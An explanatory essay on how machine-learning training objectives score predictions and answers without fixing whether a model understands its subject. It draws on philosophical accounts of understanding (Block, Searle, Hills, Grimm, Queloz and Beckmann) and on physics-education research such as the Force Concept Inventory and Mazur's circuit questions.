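# Understanding and performance in what training objectives reward

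## What a training objective measures and what it leaves open

In machine learning, developers set up an adjustable program, called a model, score its outputs, and change it in small steps so that the score improves, rather than writing out rules for translating a sentence or solving an equation. The training objective is the quantity this process raises or lowers, and developers compute it from the model's outputs. A model that predicts where Mars will be next month is scored on the position, so it gets the same score whether the position came from a law of gravitation or from a resemblance between this month's sky and one in its training data.

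A good score therefore does not show whether the model understands planetary motion, if understanding means grasping how the parts of a subject depend on one another. Philosophers dispute what such a grasp requires, and researchers dispute whether training produces it. Both disputes depend on the details of what the training objective scores, which are simple enough to work through by hand.

### Scoring a prediction

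A language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called parameters. *Compression and Intelligence* (Greene, 2026) describes how training sets their values. Developers start with random parameters and run the model over a sequence of text, where it assigns a probability to each symbol given the symbols before it. A formula turns those probabilities into a loss, a number that is low when the model gave high probability to the actual text. Backpropagation then calculates how a slight change in each parameter would alter the loss, and the training program moves every parameter a little in the direction that lowers it. Repeating this process over a very large body of text is called pretraining.

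The symbols are tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the task is next-token prediction: assigning a high probability to the next piece of a sequence. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, uses the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model receives "I really like", and the only thing that counts towards the loss at that point is the probability it gave to "chocolate". The usual measure is surprise, the negative logarithm of that probability. With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit:

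surprise = −log₂(probability of the token that occurred)

Suppose the model gave "like" a probability of 0.25 after "I really", then gave "chocolate" a probability of 0.5. The surprise is 2 bits for "like" and 1 bit for "chocolate", so the loss over the two tokens is the average, 1.5 bits. The surprise is zero when the right token had a probability of 1 and about 6.6 bits when it had a probability of 0.01, so confident mistakes raise the loss sharply. Many published figures use natural logarithms instead, which turns 1.5 bits into about 1.04 nats, and many give the perplexity, which is 2 raised to the loss in bits. Here the perplexity is about 2.8, which means that on average the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.8 equally likely tokens.

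Half of the model's probability went to words other than "chocolate". The loss at that point is the same whether that half went to "coffee" or to "seventeen". A model that favoured "seventeen" would have a higher loss on other sentences, where the next word is "coffee". Training can teach the model about chocolate, coffee and numbers only through the loss on the tokens that actually appear in the text.

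Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, writes in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that most techniques in modern AI harness an intelligence that comes from one process, training a predictor on a very large body of data. Kaplan (2026), his counterpart at Anthropic, notes in his reply, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, that pretraining loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. As Raschka points out, the loss measures prediction rather than success at tasks, yet it has continued to track how capable people find the models.

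### Scoring an answer

A model that has only been pretrained continues text, which is different from answering questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) compares how two models respond to the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, which has had only pretraining, names George W. Bush, then continues with the governor of Florida, a gambling law and a note that 2009 began on a Thursday. Tülu 3 405B, which has also had later stages of training, names Bush, gives the dates of his two terms and stops. The fact was available to both models, but they produce different kinds of text around it.

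Part of that difference comes from fine-tuning, which means training an already trained model further on a smaller dataset, such as a collection of questions with good answers. The scoring can stay the same, token by token.

Reinforcement learning works differently. The model produces a whole response, something assigns the response a reward, and training makes responses with high rewards more likely. The reward may come from a second model that imitates human judgements of which of two responses is better. It may also come from a mechanical check, as in mathematics, where a program can compare the final answer with the correct one. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describes a case of the mechanical kind. For each question the model wrote 16 attempts. An attempt earned a reward for a correct final answer and another for putting its reasoning and answer in the required format, and the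 developers placed no constraint on the reasoning itself. The training algorithm then compared each attempt with the rest of its group:

advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) ÷ standard deviation of rewards in the group

If we ignore the format reward and 4 of the 16 attempts reach the right answer, those 4 each get a reward of 1 and the other 12 get 0, for an average of 0.25. Each correct attempt then has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6, so training makes the correct attempts more likely and the wrong ones less likely. An attempt in which two errors cancel gets the same 1.7 as one with a sound derivation. Sound derivations are right more often, so they should earn more reward over thousands of questions. The method plainly raised ability, with accuracy on a 2024 American mathematics competition rising from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. But sound reasoning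 could affect training only by producing more correct answers. Lambert calls the reward in the human-preference version "at best a proxy objective", because what people prefer in a comparison is only a stand-in for what the developers want.

Next-token loss alone is an incomplete guide to a finished model that has also been trained with reinforcement learning. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, whose pretraining losses were roughly equal. GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and o3 had a score of 149, with much of the gain due to reinforcement learning.

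### Two systems with the same score

Scoring a system only on its answers does not distinguish looking them up from calculating them. Suppose two systems are trained on the 100 questions of the form "what is *a* × *b*?", where *a* and *b* are digits from 0 to 9. One looks up each product in a stored table, and the other carries out the multiplication. Both put probability 1 on the correct answer to every question, such as 56 for 7 × 8, so both have a loss of exactly zero, and further training on these questions would change neither system.

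When asked for 12 × 13, the multiplying system returns 156. The table has no entry for it, so its output depends on some detail of its construction that the 100 questions didn't test. It might return nothing, zero, or 81, its entry for the largest numbers it has.

Nor are these two the only candidates. Take the formula

*f*(*a*, *b*) = *ab* + *c* × *a*(*a* − 1)(*a* − 2) … (*a* − 9)

where *c* is any fixed number. Whenever *a* is a single digit, one of the brackets (or *a* itself) is zero, the whole added term vanishes, and the formula gives the right product. At *a* = 12 the string of factors comes to 239,500,800. With *c* = 0 the formula gives 156 for 12 × 13, and with *c* = 1 it gives 239,500,956. There is one such formula for every value of *c*, and all of them have zero loss on the 100 questions.

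A training objective is calculated from a system's outputs on a certain set of cases, so two systems that give the same outputs on every case in the set get the same score. This remains true when the training set is larger. If it included every product of numbers below 100, the small table would fail, but a table of 10,000 entries would do as well as the multiplying system. The table grows quickly as the range of numbers increases, while the method of multiplying does not, which is one reason some researchers expect large-scale prediction to favour rules over storage. Testing on held-out questions doesn't separate the two systems either if those are also single-digit questions that the table covers.

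When several systems would fit the training data equally well, which one training produces depends on the learner's inductive bias, the kinds of pattern it tends to settle on when the data permit several. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, illustrates this with curve fitting. Suppose some data points fall on a straight line and are fitted with a formula that allows very high powers of *x*. Countless wiggly curves also pass through every point. If a penalty that grows with the power is added, the fit comes out as the straight line, because the line matches the data at the lowest penalty, although the formula can still produce the wiggly curves. In this example the bias is an explicit term in the quantity that training lowers, and it is computed from the parameters, not the outputs. Wilson notes that a model's design can also build in such a bias.

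A similar penalty would push *c* towards zero in the multiplication formula, and the system would get 12 × 13 right because the true rule happens to be simple by the penalty's measure. If the training questions had all been of the form *a* × 1, the simplest rule to fit them would have been "repeat the first number". Researchers call a rule that is right throughout training but wrong elsewhere a shortcut.

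Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, trained a small language model on strings made of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's, such as aabb or aaabbb. Two rules define these strings: the counts match, and no a comes after a b. They then gave the model openings that already broke the second rule, such as abaa, and checked whether the completed strings had equal numbers of a's and b's. Such strings have probability zero in the training data, so how a model completes them doesn't affect its loss. The trained model still made the counts equal 43.7% of the time, averaged over 20 runs, while an untrained network never did.

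The researchers trained two more models with an extra term in the loss, one on data that encouraged matching counts and one on data that discouraged them. All three models reached the same minimal loss on ordinary strings but differed widely on the rule-breaking ones. Reizinger and colleagues attribute the 43.7% to inductive bias, since the loss could not have produced it. The figure is well above zero but far too low for a model that applies the rule wherever it can, and nobody could have predicted it from the ordinary loss alone.

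### Beyond the scored cases, and inside the model

The step from single-digit questions to 12 × 13 is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the cases a model is trained on and those it meets later. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) observes that the training objective leaves performance on a different distribution undetermined, because developers estimate the objective only on data from the original distribution. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) reports that models with equally good scores on held-out data similar to their training data often behaved very differently in real-world settings, even when developers had kept the model design and training data the same. Arbitrary choices during training were enough to cause these differences. Inductive bias narrows the set of candidates, but in those cases it left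 more than one.

*PAC-Bayes Beyond Parameter Space* (2026) explains that many different settings of a network's parameters produce identical outputs for every possible input, so even complete agreement in outputs leaves the parameters open. For example, swapping two internal units along with their connections only relabels them. But *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) proves that two models can come arbitrarily close to the best achievable fit while their internal representations remain dissimilar. Its experiments on image classifiers also found substantial dissimilarity between some models that performed about equally well. Whether such a difference could be a difference in understanding depends on what understanding is.

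Researchers who think a model's internals matter often describe the issue in terms of a world model, an internal representation of the states and rules that produce the data. For the planets, this might consist of masses, positions and a law of force, rather than a list of past positions. Researchers can look for a world model without examining the network's internals. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) starts from the idea that how a model extrapolates from limited information reveals which world model, if any, it has. This ties the concept closely to inductive bias.

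There are three main questions about understanding and performance. The first is whether understanding is distinct from performance, meaning success on the cases actually scored, and if so, whether it is anything more than robust competence, meaning success across varied and unfamiliar cases. The second is whether understanding emerges when a model gets good enough at prediction, or whether developers have to target it with different data, rewards or design. The third is which tests would detect understanding in a system that already answers the familiar questions correctly.

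## Is understanding anything more than reliable competence?

Asking for 12 × 13 is enough to distinguish the multiplying system from the stored table. But if a system gave good answers to every question anyone could ask it, some philosophers think that would settle whether it understood. Others think it would still matter whether the system had an explanation of the subject, or how it produced its answers internally.

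Grimm's *Understanding as Knowledge of Causes* discusses a case from the philosopher Duncan Pritchard. A family comes home to find that their house has burned down. The young son asks the fire chief why, and believes him when he says the wiring was faulty. The boy now knows the cause, since he heard it from a reliable source. But Pritchard denies that the boy understands why the house burned down, because the boy has no idea how faulty wiring could start a fire. He couldn't explain it to a friend or say which other houses might be in danger.

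The boy and the fire chief would get the same mark on a test that asked only why the house burned down. Philosophers disagree about what the chief has that the boy lacks.

### Understanding as competence

One answer is that the chief can do more. The philosopher Robert Brandom takes understanding to be practical mastery. Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *Why We Care About Understanding*, quote his advice to a mathematics student to stop waiting for an "inner light" and practise the moves until he can make them. They also quote Philipp Koralus, who holds that competence is the part of understanding worth caring about, in people and in AI. In education, David Perkins takes a similar view, treating understanding as flexible performance.

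Alan Turing did something similar with thinking. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) he called the question "Can machines think?" too meaningless to discuss and replaced it with a game. A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which, and the machine does well if the judge is often wrong. The neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson had objected that a machine might produce a sonnet by a chance arrangement of symbols, with no thought behind it. Turing answered by imagining an oral examination. The examiner asks why the sonnet compares someone to a summer's day and not a spring day, and the machine replies that "a spring day" wouldn't scan. The examiner then suggests a winter's day, which would scan, and the machine replies that nobody wants to be compared to one. Turing noted that examiners question candidates this way to find out whether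 they really understand something or have learnt it "parrot fashion".

On the competence view, the boy lacks understanding simply because he can answer one question but not closely related ones. The view also ties the dispute to evidence, because anyone who denies that a system understands, even though it succeeds everywhere, has to say what it is missing.

### Block's lookup table

Ned Block took up that challenge in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). He described a machine that passes Turing's test by looking up what to say:

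1. The organisers fix the length of the test at, say, an hour. People can type only so fast, so the number of different conversations that fit into an hour is finite.
2. A team of programmers goes through all of them and stores every conversation in which the machine's half makes sense.
3. The judge types an opening remark. The machine finds the stored conversations that begin with that remark, picks one, and prints its second line.
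4. The judge types a reply. The machine finds the stored conversations that begin with those three lines, picks one, and prints its fourth line. It carries on like this until the hour ends.

Block held that this machine has the intelligence of a toaster, and that any intelligence it displays belongs to its programmers. He concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the processing that produces it. Defenders of the competence view can't answer this objection by requiring robust competence, because the machine responds sensibly in every possible conversation of that length.

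The usual reply is that nobody could build the machine. Suppose that in the hour the judge types 10 remarks of 10 words each, and that there are only 10 plausible choices for each word. The judge's half of the conversation could then go 10¹⁰⁰ different ways, and the machine would need stored replies for all of them, but the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. A multiplication table has the same problem. Covering every pair of numbers of up to 40 digits would take 10⁸⁰ entries, while long multiplication finds any of those products with at most 1,600 single-digit multiplications and some adding.

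Block had foreseen this objection. He was attacking the definition of intelligence as the capacity to respond sensibly, which fails if an unintelligent thing could have that capacity even in principle. His argument works for anyone who agrees that the machine is unintelligent, but it gives little reason to doubt an actual system that converses well. Stuart Shieber, in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007), argues that physics limits how much information any agent can store, so success in a long enough test is strong statistical evidence that the agent is not a lookup table. Success on a fixed benchmark is not similar evidence, because a phone can easily store the answers to 10,000 known questions. Even a system too small to store every answer can store many of them and calculate the rest badly.

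### Explanations and what a person can do with them

Other philosophers think the difference between the chief and the boy is how well each grasps an explanation. Kareem Khalifa holds that understanding why something happened is knowing a correct explanation of it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021), he calls the abilities involved "especially unspecial" because scientists already use them whenever they test explanations and discard the poor ones. Michael Strevens also ties understanding to grasping a correct explanation, and he thinks a good explanation leaves out whatever made no difference to the outcome. If Rasputin survived a dose of poison and then drowned in a river, a good explanation of his death would leave out the poison.

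The boy is an awkward case for this view because in one sense he does know the correct explanation. Bradford Skow similarly argues that someone can know that litmus paper turned red because it touched acid and still not understand why it turned red. Khalifa measures understanding by how far a person gets the benefits of knowing a good explanation, so he could reply that the boy, who gets very few of them, understands very little. But that reply raises the question of what the benefits are.

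Alison Hills gives the most detailed answer. She counts six abilities as necessary for understanding why something is so. In the list below, which follows the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology*, *p* is the fact to be explained and *q* is the reason for it, while *p*′ and *q*′ are a similar fact and a similar reason. The person can:

1. follow someone else's explanation of why *p*;
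2. explain why *p* in his or her own words;
3. conclude from *q* that *p* is true, or probably true;
4. conclude from *q*′ that *p*′ is true, or probably true;
5. give *q* as the right explanation on hearing that *p*;
6. give *q*′ as the right explanation on hearing that *p*′.

The boy can manage the fifth ability, since he only has to repeat what the chief told him. For the fourth, he would have to hear about a frayed cable in a neighbour's shed and conclude that the shed might catch fire. Hills allows that people can have these abilities to different degrees, and that some cases may require other abilities too. In one of her moral examples, someone who accepts on authority that eating meat is wrong, because farmed animals suffer, may have no idea what follows about fish or about animals kept in better conditions.

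Grimm instead ties understanding to the ability to answer what the philosopher James Woodward calls "what if things were different" questions. Suppose the boy thinks about what the chief said and sees that with sound wiring the house would not have burned. Grimm would credit him with some understanding, because he can now answer one such question. The chief can answer many more. Similarly, a cook knows that her eyes are watering because of the onions, and a chemist also knows that an onion without certain sulphur compounds would leave her eyes dry. Grimm argues that if only the chemist's knowledge counted as understanding, someone could demand the underlying physics too, and most everyday understanding would no longer count. He also extends the idea beyond causes to other kinds of dependence, such as the way a painting's beauty depends on its colours, which allows for understanding in subjects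 like mathematics, where nothing causes anything.

For Henk de Regt, understanding in science depends on being able to use a theory. He calls a theory intelligible to scientists if they can see roughly what follows from it without doing exact calculations. Someone who understands the theory that a gas consists of moving molecules can work out that heating a sealed container raises the pressure, because faster molecules strike the walls harder and more often. De Regt separates this skill from the feeling of having understood, which he considers neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding. Psychologists have good evidence that the feeling is misleading. Frank Keil found that people often think they understand how a helicopter gets its lift, or how pedals drive a bicycle, but are badly wrong.

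Not everyone accepts that understanding requires abilities. Christoph Kelp imagines a being that knows everything, including which facts follow from which, but never draws an inference or makes a prediction. He thinks it would still understand everything. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a defender of abilities will deny that knowing every fact is enough. The example therefore mostly persuades people who already agree with Kelp.

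Block's machine raises a more serious difficulty. In an hour's conversation, a judge could test all six of Hills's abilities and ask any number of Grimm's questions, and the machine would give sensible replies. If sensible replies are enough for understanding, Hills's account is a competence view with a harder test; otherwise, understanding must depend on how the replies are produced.

### An organisation that produces the competence

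In *Understanding as Compression*, Wilkenfeld recalls a fellow graduate student who prepared for a logic exam by memorising an entire proof that a system of logic is sound, meaning that its rules never lead from truths to a falsehood. If he had forgotten even a trivial step, he would have been lost. An experienced logician usually can't recite such a proof, but she remembers a few facts about its structure and uses general methods to rebuild the rest.

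Wilkenfeld defines understanding comparatively: one person understands something better than another, in a given context, to the extent that they can generate more useful information about it from a shorter accurate representation, using some process for unpacking it. He has memorized the multiplication table up to 12, but he also remembers how to add and knows that multiplication is repeated addition, so he can produce the same products from much less stored information. Storing the answers therefore doesn't rule out understanding them. A model could likewise contain both a table and a method, and its answers to familiar questions might come from either.

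One objection is that some ways of shortening a text have nothing to do with its subject. If a proof contains a long run of similar symbols, a rule for generating that run saves memory but doesn't help anyone understand the logic. Wilkenfeld replies that he is describing understanding in people, who would rarely find such a rule useful. That reply doesn't apply to neural networks, which have no particular need to compress information in the ways people do.

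Queloz and Beckmann distinguish understanding from compression. A stenographer could fit Tycho Brahe's observations of the planets into a much thinner book by copying them in shorthand. Kepler's three laws also shorten the records, and they let a reader work out where Venus will be next month. Both are compression, measured by the combined length of the rules and whatever the rules leave unexplained, but only Kepler's laws improve our understanding of the heavens, because they exploit patterns in how planets move rather than in how Brahe wrote.

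By their definition, a cognitive system understands a domain if and only if it has a "structure-sensitive mental model" that helps it predict and compress data in that domain. Like a world model, a mental model here has parts that are related in much the same way as the parts of the thing it represents. Understanding is deeper when the model is more compact, more accurate on new data and applicable to a wider range of cases. So Newton, whose laws also cover moons, comets and tides, understood more than Kepler.

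Queloz and Beckmann also offer an account of why people have a concept of understanding. We constantly need to know whose competence is robust, so that we can decide whom to rely on and whom to learn from. Track records are a poor guide because they take effort to assemble, usually cover routine conditions, and can make fragile success look robust. So people ask a doctor to explain the diagnosis, or ask a mechanic what would happen if the thermostat stuck. Their Proxy Hypothesis holds that the concept of understanding serves as an efficient proxy for robust competence, because understanding is one of the things that produce it. There are other sources too. Achilles won his battles largely through strength, speed and reflexes, and a mental model of combat contributed much less.

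This concedes much to Brandom and Koralus, since competence is the reason for caring about understanding. Koralus could add that if understanding matters only as a stand-in for competence, it should matter less wherever people can measure competence directly, and developers can ask a model far more questions than any employer can ask a doctor. Queloz and Beckmann would answer that two agents with identical records can differ on cases nobody has tried, and that knowing how an agent works helps predict how it will handle them. This reply is strong for machines that people will use in conditions their developers did not foresee, but much weaker for a machine that does a single task in conditions that hardly change.

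The usual signs of understanding may be less reliable in machines than in people. Queloz and Beckmann say that the signs are reliable because it is difficult, "at least for human agents", to explain, predict and cope with hard cases consistently without a mental model. A person who explains planetary orbits clearly and answers follow-up questions can hardly have memorised it all. A language model has trained on a vast number of human explanations, so a clear explanation from it is weaker evidence of understanding.

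A poor explanation is weaker evidence too. Queloz and Beckmann think that people's need to show others they can be trusted, and to teach what they know, pushes human understanding towards a few principles that fit into a conversation. Training for predictive accuracy alone doesn't create this pressure. They expect it to lead to what they call opaque understanding, which predicts well but is too complicated to communicate. People sometimes have roughly this kind of understanding, as when a chess grandmaster judges a position correctly but can't fully say why.

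### Searle's room

If understanding consists in having the right inner organisation, a computer program might have it. John Searle denied this in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). His immediate target was programs by Roger Schank and colleagues that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned to a crisp, and storms out without paying. The story doesn't mention whether he ate it, but a program with stored information about restaurants could answer that he did not. Supporters took this as a sign that the program understood the story.

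Searle imagines himself locked in a room. He knows no Chinese, and people outside pass him three batches of Chinese writing. They call the first batch background information, the second a story and the third questions, though to him all three are meaningless shapes. He also has a book of rules in English which tells him, purely from the shapes, which other shapes to pass back out. The people outside call the book a program and call his output answers. With good enough rules and enough practice, his answers are as good as those of a native speaker. The argument then runs as follows:

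1. Searle does everything that a computer running the program would do.
2. Searle does not understand a word of the story.
3. So running the program is not enough for understanding.

Nothing here depends on which program it is, since Searle could in principle carry out any program by hand.

Defenders of the best-known answer, the systems reply, accept the second step but reject the conclusion. They argue that Searle is only one part of a system that also includes the rules, the stored information and his notes, and that any understanding belongs to the whole system. Searle responded that he could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head, without the room. He would then be the whole system, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

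This response is weaker than it looks. The man who has memorised the rules can answer a question about the hamburger correctly in Chinese but can't say anything about it when asked in English. He now seems to have two sets of abilities that share almost no information, so his sincere report in English that he understands nothing doesn't settle whether the other set amounts to understanding. Daniel Dennett and Douglas Hofstadter add that the example gets much of its force from the picture of a man with a handbook. Rules that could sustain a conversation would fill a vast library, and a single reply might take him longer than a lifetime, so it is hard to trust anyone's intuition about the case.

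The robot reply is to connect the program to cameras and mechanical arms, so that its symbols have some link to actual hamburgers. Searle answered that the camera signals would reach him as more symbols he didn't understand. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller revived the question of whether symbols alone can carry meaning in the debate over language models, with a story about an octopus that learns language only from intercepted messages.

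Block's and Searle's arguments have different consequences for testing. Block objected to one kind of processing, so an investigator can check whether a system works that way. Searle objected to all programs, because he thought that understanding depends on physical powers that brains have and programs lack. If he is right, the multiplying system understands no more arithmetic than the table does, and neither better answers nor a better internal structure would change that. His argument can't help anyone decide which of two models understands a subject better, even if its conclusion is true. An investigator who wants to compare them needs Wilkenfeld's account or Queloz and Beckmann's, or else has to settle for comparing their competence.

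### Whether understanding has to be true

Nobody can know something false. If the boy wrongly believed that an arsonist had burned the house down, most philosophers would also deny that he understood why it burned. They disagree much more about whether understanding a whole subject requires true beliefs.

Catherine Elgin argues that even the central claims can be false. Copernicus held that the Earth moves round the Sun in a circle. Kepler replaced the circle with an ellipse, and later physics revised the picture again. Copernicus's theory was still plainly an advance on the Earth-centred one before it, and Elgin thinks it would be perverse not to call that an advance in understanding. Linda Zagzebski goes further and suggests that a falsehood can sometimes serve better than the truth. The rule that a falling object speeds up by 32 feet per second every second leaves out the pull of everything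 except the Earth, but for most purposes it gives people a better understanding than the full truth, which is too complicated for them to use.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes problems with the view that understanding doesn't require any true beliefs. On that view, a coherent delusion could count as understanding, and two people who contradict each other on every point could understand a subject equally well. People also take back claims to understanding when they learn they were mistaken, as students do after a bad grade. Jonathan Kvanvig therefore takes the middle position that understanding tolerates false beliefs at the edges of a subject but not at its centre. He would have to explain which beliefs are central, and why one central mistake in a large and otherwise accurate body of beliefs should rule out understanding entirely.

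Some of the apparent falsehoods may not be beliefs. Scientists use the ideal gas law, which leaves out the long-range forces between molecules, and Pritchard points out that they can use it without believing it. Strevens adds that readers can learn from the omission that those forces make no difference to the behaviour in question. These points deal well with deliberate simplifications, but they don't help with Copernicus, who believed that the planets move in circles.

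They are also hard to apply to a neural network, since it is not obvious how to tell whether a network believes a simplification or merely uses it. A graded standard is easier to apply. Queloz and Beckmann make accuracy on new data part of the depth of understanding, so a network that predicted the planets' positions with circular orbits would have some understanding of them, and one that used ellipses would have more. Wilkenfeld includes accuracy in his definition but says that a reader persuaded by Elgin can delete it.

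Philosophers also disagree about whether understanding depends on where a person's beliefs came from. Kvanvig describes a reader who learns the history of the Comanche from a book and whose beliefs about it are all true, but only by luck. He thinks she understands the history even if she doesn't know it. Pritchard agrees if she happened to pick the one reliable book on a shelf of bad ones, but not if the book was a collection of rumours that turned out to be right. Kvanvig thinks understanding depends mainly on how the pieces of information fit together in the reader's mind. If he is right, the fact that developers trained a model only to predict text is not in itself an objection to the claim that it understands something.

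### Criteria that can be applied to a model

An investigator can look for the following in a trained model, though philosophers differ about how much each one proves:

1. **Explaining.** The model states briefly why an answer is right and picks out the principle behind it. Strevens, Khalifa and Hills all give explanation a central place, and Queloz and Beckmann count it as a sign that a compact mental model is at work.
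2. **Applying to new cases.** The model succeeds on problems unlike those in its training data, including hard ones. Every account here supports this criterion except Searle's. For Brandom and Koralus it is close to being the whole of understanding, and it corresponds to the fourth and sixth abilities on Hills's list.
3. **Answering counterfactual questions.** The model says correctly what would change, and what would stay the same, if some condition were different. This is Grimm's criterion above all, and Queloz and Beckmann adopt it too.
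4. **Errors that form a pattern.** The model's mistakes follow from the limits of its assumptions, in the way that Newton's laws get the orbit of Mercury slightly wrong by a steady amount. Queloz and Beckmann propose this one, and they take erratic failure as a sign that understanding is absent.
5. **Economical inner structure.** The answers come from a compact internal representation that reflects how the subject itself hangs together. Wilkenfeld and Queloz and Beckmann support this directly, and Block's machine is the reason for wanting it. Brandom and Koralus have no need of it, except as a clue to how the model will perform on cases that nobody has tried.

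## How teachers tell understanding from a good exam score

A student can pass a physics exam by memorising which equations go with which kind of problem. In the 1980s, physics education researchers began checking how many students did this. They asked questions about everyday objects, which anyone who understood the principle could answer without a calculation. Students with good marks often got them wrong.

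### Simple questions about forces and circuits

*Force Concept Inventory* (Hestenes, Wells and Swackhamer, 1992) turned questions of this kind into a standard test of 29 multiple-choice items. Each item offers one answer that follows from Newton's laws and several wrong answers that match common beliefs. In one, a large truck hits a small car. The two vehicles push on each other equally hard by Newton's third law, but many students who can recite the law answer that the truck pushes harder. Other wrong answers fit the belief that a moving object carries a supply of push that gradually runs out. Hestenes and colleagues thought teachers could learn more from the errors than from the correct answers, since students sometimes guess right. They set a score of about 80% as the threshold for consistently Newtonian thinking.

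They gathered scores from more than 2,000 students, including these classes:

| Class | Before the course | After the course | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona high schools, regular | 27% | 48% | 612 |
| Arizona high schools, honours | 33% | 56% | 118 |
| Malcolm Wells's regular class | 28% | 64% | 18 |
| Malcolm Wells's honours class | 42% | 78% | 30 |
| Arizona State University, regular | 52% | 63% | 139 |
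| Harvard, regular | no score | 77% | 186 |

Each question has five options, so guessing would give about 20%. The regular Arizona classes started close to that, at 27%, and finished at 48%. Knowing more mathematics didn't seem to help much, as the groups' scores on an algebra test didn't correlate significantly with their results. Wells, one of the test's three designers, got better results with his own teaching method, but when the Arizona teachers took a six-week workshop in it, their students' scores hardly changed.

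In *Confessions of a converted lecturer*, Eric Mazur (2007) recalls reading earlier work by Hestenes's group in 1990 and thinking that his Harvard students would surely do better. He gave them the group's test. One student asked whether to answer according to what Mazur had taught or by "the way I think about these things". The results were poor enough that Mazur started including two questions on the same physics in his exams, one easy and conceptual, the other a standard calculation.

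His best-known pair of questions comes from a midterm in the spring of 1991. The easy question showed three identical light bulbs, A, B and C, in series with a battery, and a switch that connects a plain wire across bulb C when it closes. Students had to say what closing the switch would do to the bulbs, the current and the power. The current bypasses C through the wire, so C goes out. The battery then drives two bulbs instead of three, so if their resistance stays the same, the current rises by half and A and B get brighter. The harder question asked for numerical values in another circuit. To find them, students had to set up and solve two equations from Kirchhoff's laws (currents balance at every junction, and voltages balance around every loop).

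The class averaged 6.9 out of 10 on the calculation and 4.9 on the bulbs. Of the students, 52% got roughly equal marks on the two, 39% did substantially worse on the bulbs, and 9% did worse on the calculation. Some scored 10 on the calculation and zero on the bulbs. More than 40% of the class believed that closing the switch left the battery's current unchanged, and that the current split in two at one junction and rejoined at the next.

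The marking exaggerates the gap a little, because a student with that one false belief loses most of the ten marks. The mistake is still serious, because the student doesn't see that a change in one part of a circuit alters the current everywhere else, and understanding circuits is largely a matter of seeing that. A student can still apply Kirchhoff's laws to a diagram by routine, without any idea of what the current will do.

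Teachers and researchers have this problem too. Lillian McDermott, a physicist at the University of Washington, asked them a similarly simple question about the brightness of bulbs. About 15% of high-school physics teachers got it right, as did about the same share of university science staff outside physics and about 70% of physics teaching assistants and postdoctoral researchers. People who reasoned as if bulbs use up current could often state that current is conserved.

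Mazur responded by changing his lectures to a method he calls Peer Instruction. He talks for a few minutes and then puts a conceptual question to the class. Students answer alone, try to convince their neighbours, and answer again. After one question about buoyancy, 29% of the class changed from a wrong answer to the right one, and 3% changed from right to wrong. The average gain on the Force Concept Inventory was about twice what he had seen with conventional lectures. He also gave his 1991 class the 1985 final exam, made up of conventional problems, and the average was markedly higher, although he now spent less class time on solving problems. Crouch and Mazur (2001), in *Peer Instruction*, report improvement in both conceptual reasoning and calculation over ten years of such courses. These comparisons can't isolate the effect of the discussions, because they are between different years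 and Mazur also changed other things about the course, but they make it unlikely that spending class time on concepts weakens students' calculation.

### Flexible performance

David Perkins's view of understanding as flexible performance fits these results well. For Perkins, a student who can repeat Newton's laws and work the exercises at the end of the chapter has shown knowledge and a routine skill. To show understanding, the student has to do something with the laws that they haven't practised, such as explaining them in new terms, finding a fresh example, or predicting what happens in an odd case. Perkins gives the example of astronauts having a snowball fight while floating in space. A student who understands Newton's third law will realise that everyone who throws a snowball drifts backwards.

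On this view, whether a question tests understanding depends on what the person has done before. Mazur's question about bulbs would have been a poor test for a class that had spent a week on circuits with a wire across one bulb. An examiner therefore needs to know how the candidates prepared as well as what they answered.

### Near and far transfer

Psychologists call it transfer when people use what they learned in one setting to succeed, or to learn, in another. Perkins and Gavriel Salomon distinguish near transfer, as when someone who can drive a car drives a small truck, from far transfer, as when a chess player applies the principle of controlling the centre to politics or a military campaign. There is no agreed unit for this distance. A problem can differ from the original in its subject matter, its wording, where people encounter it, or how much time has passed.

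Teachers once took far transfer for granted, and many believed that learning Latin strengthened the mind for everything else. Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth tested this kind of belief in 1901. They had people practise estimating the areas of rectangles, with feedback, until they improved, and then asked them to estimate the areas of circles and triangles. The practice helped little with the new shapes, as Bransford and Schwartz recount in *Rethinking Transfer*. Thorndike and Woodworth concluded that there was no general ability to estimate area, only habits specific to particular kinds of figure. Ninety years later, the psychologist Douglas Detterman reviewed the later research and found nothing to overturn that conclusion. He thought transfer was rare and depended on how similar the two situations were.

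In 1908, Charles Judd reported an experiment in which two groups of boys threw darts at a target under water. Light bends at the surface, so the target isn't where it appears to be. Judd had explained refraction to one group beforehand. With the target 12 inches down, the two groups did about equally well, since both had to learn the throw by practice. When Judd raised the target to 4 inches, the boys who knew about refraction adjusted quickly and the others kept missing, a difference that their scores at 12 inches had not shown.

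Many experiments fail to find transfer, sometimes because the participants never learned the original material well enough to transfer it. Bransford and Schwartz trace a number of reported failures to this. In other cases, people learned a principle from a single vivid example and tied it to the details of that example. Teaching the same idea in several settings helps with this problem.

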